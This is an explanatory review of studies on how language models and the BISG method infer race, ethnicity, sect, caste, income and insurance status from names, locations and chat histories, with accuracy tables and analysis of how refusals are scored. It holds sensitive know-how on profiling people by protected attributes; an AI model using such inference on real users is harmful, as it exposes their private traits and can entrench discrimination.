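People seldom write down their ethnicity or financial details. In the 315 chat messages that Zhou and colleagues audited, GPT-4o labelled 324 names and 78 ages, but only 22 incomes, 17 other financial details, 14 ethnicities and 3 races. Their result of 0 of 18 for ethnicity in the legal questions came from a single detail. Some people also keep their income private when asked directly. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 1,000 Twitter users covering nine attributes.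 Income is the only attribute whose published answers include "prefer not to say", which 4.9% chose.

Much of the variation in the results for finances comes from differences in the number of possible values and the available clues. GPT-4 chose the correct income band from a few options for 62.5% of 40 Reddit users, but GPT-4o gave the correct net worth for only 1% of famous people, and a random account number is even harder to recover.

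### Predicting race from a name

American researchers have long estimated race with a statistical method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census figures on who has a surname with figures on who lives in an area:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the races must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 9 in 10,000 White Americans live in a given suburb. BISG then gives a resident with that surname a 10% probability of being Black. If the two shares for the suburb were reversed, the probability would be 90%.

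In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) compared language models with BISG on voters who had stated their race when they registered. The Florida sample had 10,000 voters split equally among four groups, so always guessing one group would be right 25% of the time. The models saw each voter's full name and county. The version of BISG in the table also used first and middle names, which makes the comparison fairer.

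| Florida voters | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | BISG with full names |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 48.9% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 51.2% | 60.4% |
| All | 83.8% | 70.5% | 78.0% |

The three methods are within about 3 points of each other for White and Hispanic voters. Nearly all of the difference between the methods comes from Black and Asian voters. Many Black Americans share surnames with White Americans, so a method has to rely more on the first name or the address.

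Dasanaike tested 35 language models on smaller samples from four states, and 30 of them beat the standard version of BISG, which uses only surnames and counties, in every state. At the models' lowest reasoning settings, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the full-name version in all four states.

Two results suggest that the models infer race from names rather than recall individual voters' records. North Carolina publishes its voter file online, so the models could in principle have memorised it, but Gemini 3.0 Flash also beat standard BISG by about 10 points in Alabama and South Carolina, which do not post theirs. Pipal and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, was about as accurate on voters who had registered after its training data ended as on earlier ones.

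Names also limit what any method can infer. Pipal and colleagues compared three language models with older tools on 17,998 North Carolina voters. The best older tool, pyethnicity, a small neural network trained on voter files, was right for 78.5% of them. Among the voters it got wrong, the language models were right for only 11% to 21% of those they labelled, which is worse than picking one of the four groups at random. The methods tend to fail on the same people, probably because those people's names point to a different group.

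### How an overall rate can hide a minority

An overall accuracy of 80% can conceal an accuracy of 17% for Black people. When Pipal and colleagues ran BISG with surnames alone, it was right for 95.7% of the White voters it labelled, 79.2% of the Hispanic voters, 61.5% of the Asian voters and 16.7% of the Black voters. It labelled 82% of the Black voters as White. They then weighted the four groups by their approximate shares of the US population:

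0.61 × 95.7% + 0.13 × 16.7% + 0.20 × 79.2% + 0.06 × 61.5% = 80.1%

In the original sample, where White voters were 28% of the total, the same predictions scored 63.5%, and the only difference was the mix of people.

Language models can fail in the same way. With reasoning set to high, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 91% of the voters in Dasanaike's evenly divided sample as White, and only 33% of its labels were correct. With reasoning off, 73% were correct.

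Some people can't be classified correctly because the list of possible answers leaves them out. Pipal and colleagues also sampled 2,000 voters who had chosen another category, about a quarter of them American Indian. None of the tools could return "American Indian", so their accuracy for these voters would be 0% however informative their names were. The researchers therefore left this group out of the main accuracy figures.

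BISG's errors also depend on where people live. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026), an earlier version of the same research, BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and more than 65% in the richest. This happens because BISG's formula assigns a lower probability of being Black to anyone who lives in a mostly White neighbourhood. In the later version, using a language model nearly halved this effect for Black voters in three states but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters.

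### Sect, caste and tribe

Outside the United States, "ethnicity" may refer to a religious sect, a caste or a tribe. BISG needs counts of each surname by group, which few countries publish. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, 2026) proposes replacing the counts with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. Dasanaike instead asked language models to classify people directly.

In Lebanon, where the voter file records religion, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose the correct sect out of seven for 66.5% of 3,500 voters. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

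The same categories can also be easier to infer in one region than another. Indian law reserves some public posts for historically disadvantaged groups, which it sorts into official categories. Gemini chose the right category out of four for 75.3% of people in land records from Bihar and 57.7% of village council heads in Rajasthan. Surnames often indicate a caste in Bihar but often do not in Rajasthan. The attribute, the model and the number of possible values were the same in both cases, so the gap fits the explanation that accuracy depends on context.

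### Can models infer race from writing?

There is less evidence about race and writing. The eight attributes that Staab and colleagues tested on Reddit users do not include race or ethnicity, and neither does the synthetic data set modelled on that test.

The study by Pagan and colleagues gives indirect evidence that posts contain some clues to race. Three language models chose which tweets to recommend after reading only the text. Black authors wrote a smaller share of the tweets the models recommended than of those they passed over, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Differences in topic, length and tone accounted for much of this gap, which remained statistically significant only for Claude after the researchers adjusted for them. The models may have responded to features of writing that vary between groups, but this does not show that they could have named an author's race.

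### A simulation with race, income and health insurance

Kaneko and colleagues included race and finances in the same test. They built 300 profiles from answers to the 2024 American Community Survey, each with 24 attributes from a single respondent, including race, Hispanic origin, personal and household income, and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each person in 80 conversations with a support chatbot, asking for help with everyday matters.

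The chatbot summarised every conversation, but could read its earlier summaries before replying in only one of the experiment's two versions. After every fifth conversation, the chatbot's underlying model read all the summaries and chose a value for each attribute from a list, or answered "undetermined".

By the end, the four models tested had inferred 56% to 65% of the values correctly with memory and 50% to 57% without it. These averages give less weight to overlapping attributes, such as personal and household income. Memory helped because the chatbot brought up things it had recorded or guessed, and users often confirmed them. For example, if a chatbot assumes that Hannah works shifts, she may reply that she has just moved to nights.

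The models rarely abstained, answering "undetermined" for 3% to 5% of the attributes with memory and 5% to 7% without. This rose to between 10% and 15% when a strict filter blocked any message that gave a clue to an attribute. Kaneko and colleagues do not break these figures down by attribute, so it is unclear whether the models abstained more often on race than on age.

They also don't give separate accuracies for race or Hispanic origin. Their graphs include a line for always choosing the most common value, but without a number. If an attribute has k possible values, the most common one must cover at least 1/k of the people. Averaged over the 24 attributes, this gives a lower limit of 24% before weighting. The true figure is probably well above that, because the values are not equally common.

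### What a user's refusal gives away

Kaneko and colleagues report results by value for five attributes, as part of a test of what happens when a user declines to discuss something. For each attribute, they chose in advance one or more values that people might want to hide. They used the conversations in which the chatbot had mentioned the attribute and a filter stopped users from stating it. The table compares the accuracy of the model's next guess when the user had declined with its accuracy when the user had not.

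| Sensitive value | Declined: people with it / others | Accuracy for people with it: no refusal → refusal | Accuracy for others: no refusal → refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21% / 7% | 27% → 41% | 90% → 71% |
| Not a citizen | 24% / 5% | 23% → 39% | 94% → 80% |
| Has a disability | 18% / 6% | 29% → 38% | 86% → 74% |
| Unemployed | 15% / 6% | 24% → 31% | 91% → 83% |
| Income in the lowest two bands | 12% / 5% | 33% → 37% | 75% → 68% |

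After a refusal, the guesses moved towards the sensitive value for every attribute. For example, people without health insurance were more likely to be exposed as uninsured, and insured people to be mistaken for uninsured. The shift was largest for insurance and smallest for income.

A refusal is a real clue, since uninsured users declined three times as often as insured ones. If 10% of a population has no insurance, Bayes' rule raises the probability for someone who declines to

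(0.10 × 0.21) / (0.10 × 0.21 + 0.90 × 0.07) = 25%

Three out of four people who decline would still be insured, so a model that guessed "uninsured" after every refusal would usually be wrong.

Even when they answered, the models were far less accurate for people with the sensitive values. If nine in ten people were insured, the model's accuracy of 90% for them and 27% for the uninsured would give an overall rate of 84%, lower than the 90% it would score by always answering "insured".

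The 75% accuracy for users above the lowest two income bands is high for an attribute with 16 bands. But it covers only conversations in which the chatbot had already brought up the user's income, so the summaries may have contained more clues than usual.

These results come from simulated people, and Claude determined when each of them would decline. The pattern therefore reflects one model's predictions about what people prefer to hide. Real users might, for instance, be more open about a disability than about their salary.

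### Do models refuse to guess ethnicity or finances?

Some models refuse to guess race much more often than gender, but others do not. The best comparison comes from Pipal and colleagues, who asked three models to infer the race and gender of 300 political scientists from their names and countries. A refusal here means an empty answer or a statement that the model would not classify the person.

| Model | Race: refused | Race: "Unknown" | Gender: refused | Gender: "Unknown" |
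|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.3% | 15.7% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 5.3% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.0% | 10.7% | 0% | 17.7% |

Haiku was the only model that withheld more answers about race than about gender in this test. It refused to give a race for 20.9% of the North Carolina voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29.0%.

In *The Model Hears You* (2025), GPT-4 refused every request to identify a speaker's ethnicity from a recording, for all seven groups tested. But the requests concerned stereotyping, a school dress code violation and a rape case, so the model may have refused because of these topics as well as the question about ethnicity.

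*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) tested what models could infer from personal videos. GPT-4o mini returned "unknown" for income in 99.4% of cases. The rates were similar for marital status (99.6%) and occupation (96.5%), so the result was not specific to income. Many of the videos contained too little evidence.

None of these studies compares refusals for ethnicity, finances, age and location under the same instructions, so they don't show that models in general protect ethnicity or finances more than age or location.

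Instructions can also create such differences. In one test, Khan and colleagues told the model to name a user's sex only if the text contained an explicit or concrete gendered reference to the user. For income, the model had to choose one of four levels if the text supported an inference, even without direct evidence. The stricter rule for sex could therefore explain a higher rate of "Unknown" answers.

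### When a withheld answer counts as an error

If researchers score refusals as errors, the accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model refused to answer or couldn't answer correctly. The table shows how this scoring affects Haiku's results for the North Carolina voters.

| Group | Haiku gave a usable answer | Right when it answered | Right among all voters | Gemini 2.5 Flash: right among all voters |
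|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% | 81.4% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% | 44.4% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| All | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% | 71.2% |

Haiku was the most accurate of the ten tools on the voters it labelled, but the least accurate when missing answers counted as errors. Counting missing answers as errors also changes the ranking of the groups. Haiku was right about nearly all the White voters it labelled, but its accuracy across all White voters was less than half its accuracy across all Asian voters.

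If no answers had been withheld, Haiku's accuracy would have been between 45.1% (if all the missing answers were wrong) and 94.6% (if all were right).

In a smaller test on 200 voters, rewording the request raised the share that Haiku labelled from 50% to 82%, but the accuracy of its labels fell from 80% to 61%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about a third of the additional ones were right. This suggests that Haiku often withheld an answer because the name provided little information.

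The other test suggests that Haiku withheld answers it could have given. When Pipal and colleagues added the county to each name, Gemini became slightly more accurate, so the county was useful information. But the share of voters that Haiku labelled fell from 53.8% to 31.1%. If missing answers were scored as errors, its accuracy would drop from 48% to 29%. Pipal and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to refuse a request that seems to concern an identifiable person.

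Wording alone can produce a result close to zero. When the researchers asked for "ethnic or cultural background" and renamed the categories, Haiku labelled only 1% of the 200 voters, while Gemini labelled 90%. A study that used this wording and scored refusals as errors would report that Haiku can recover almost no one's ethnicity.

Tests can score abstentions in opposite ways. *DAIQ* (2025) gives models questions that contain no clue to who wrote them and counts any guess about the writer's demographics as a fault. A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on *DAIQ* but 0% on a test that counts abstentions as errors.
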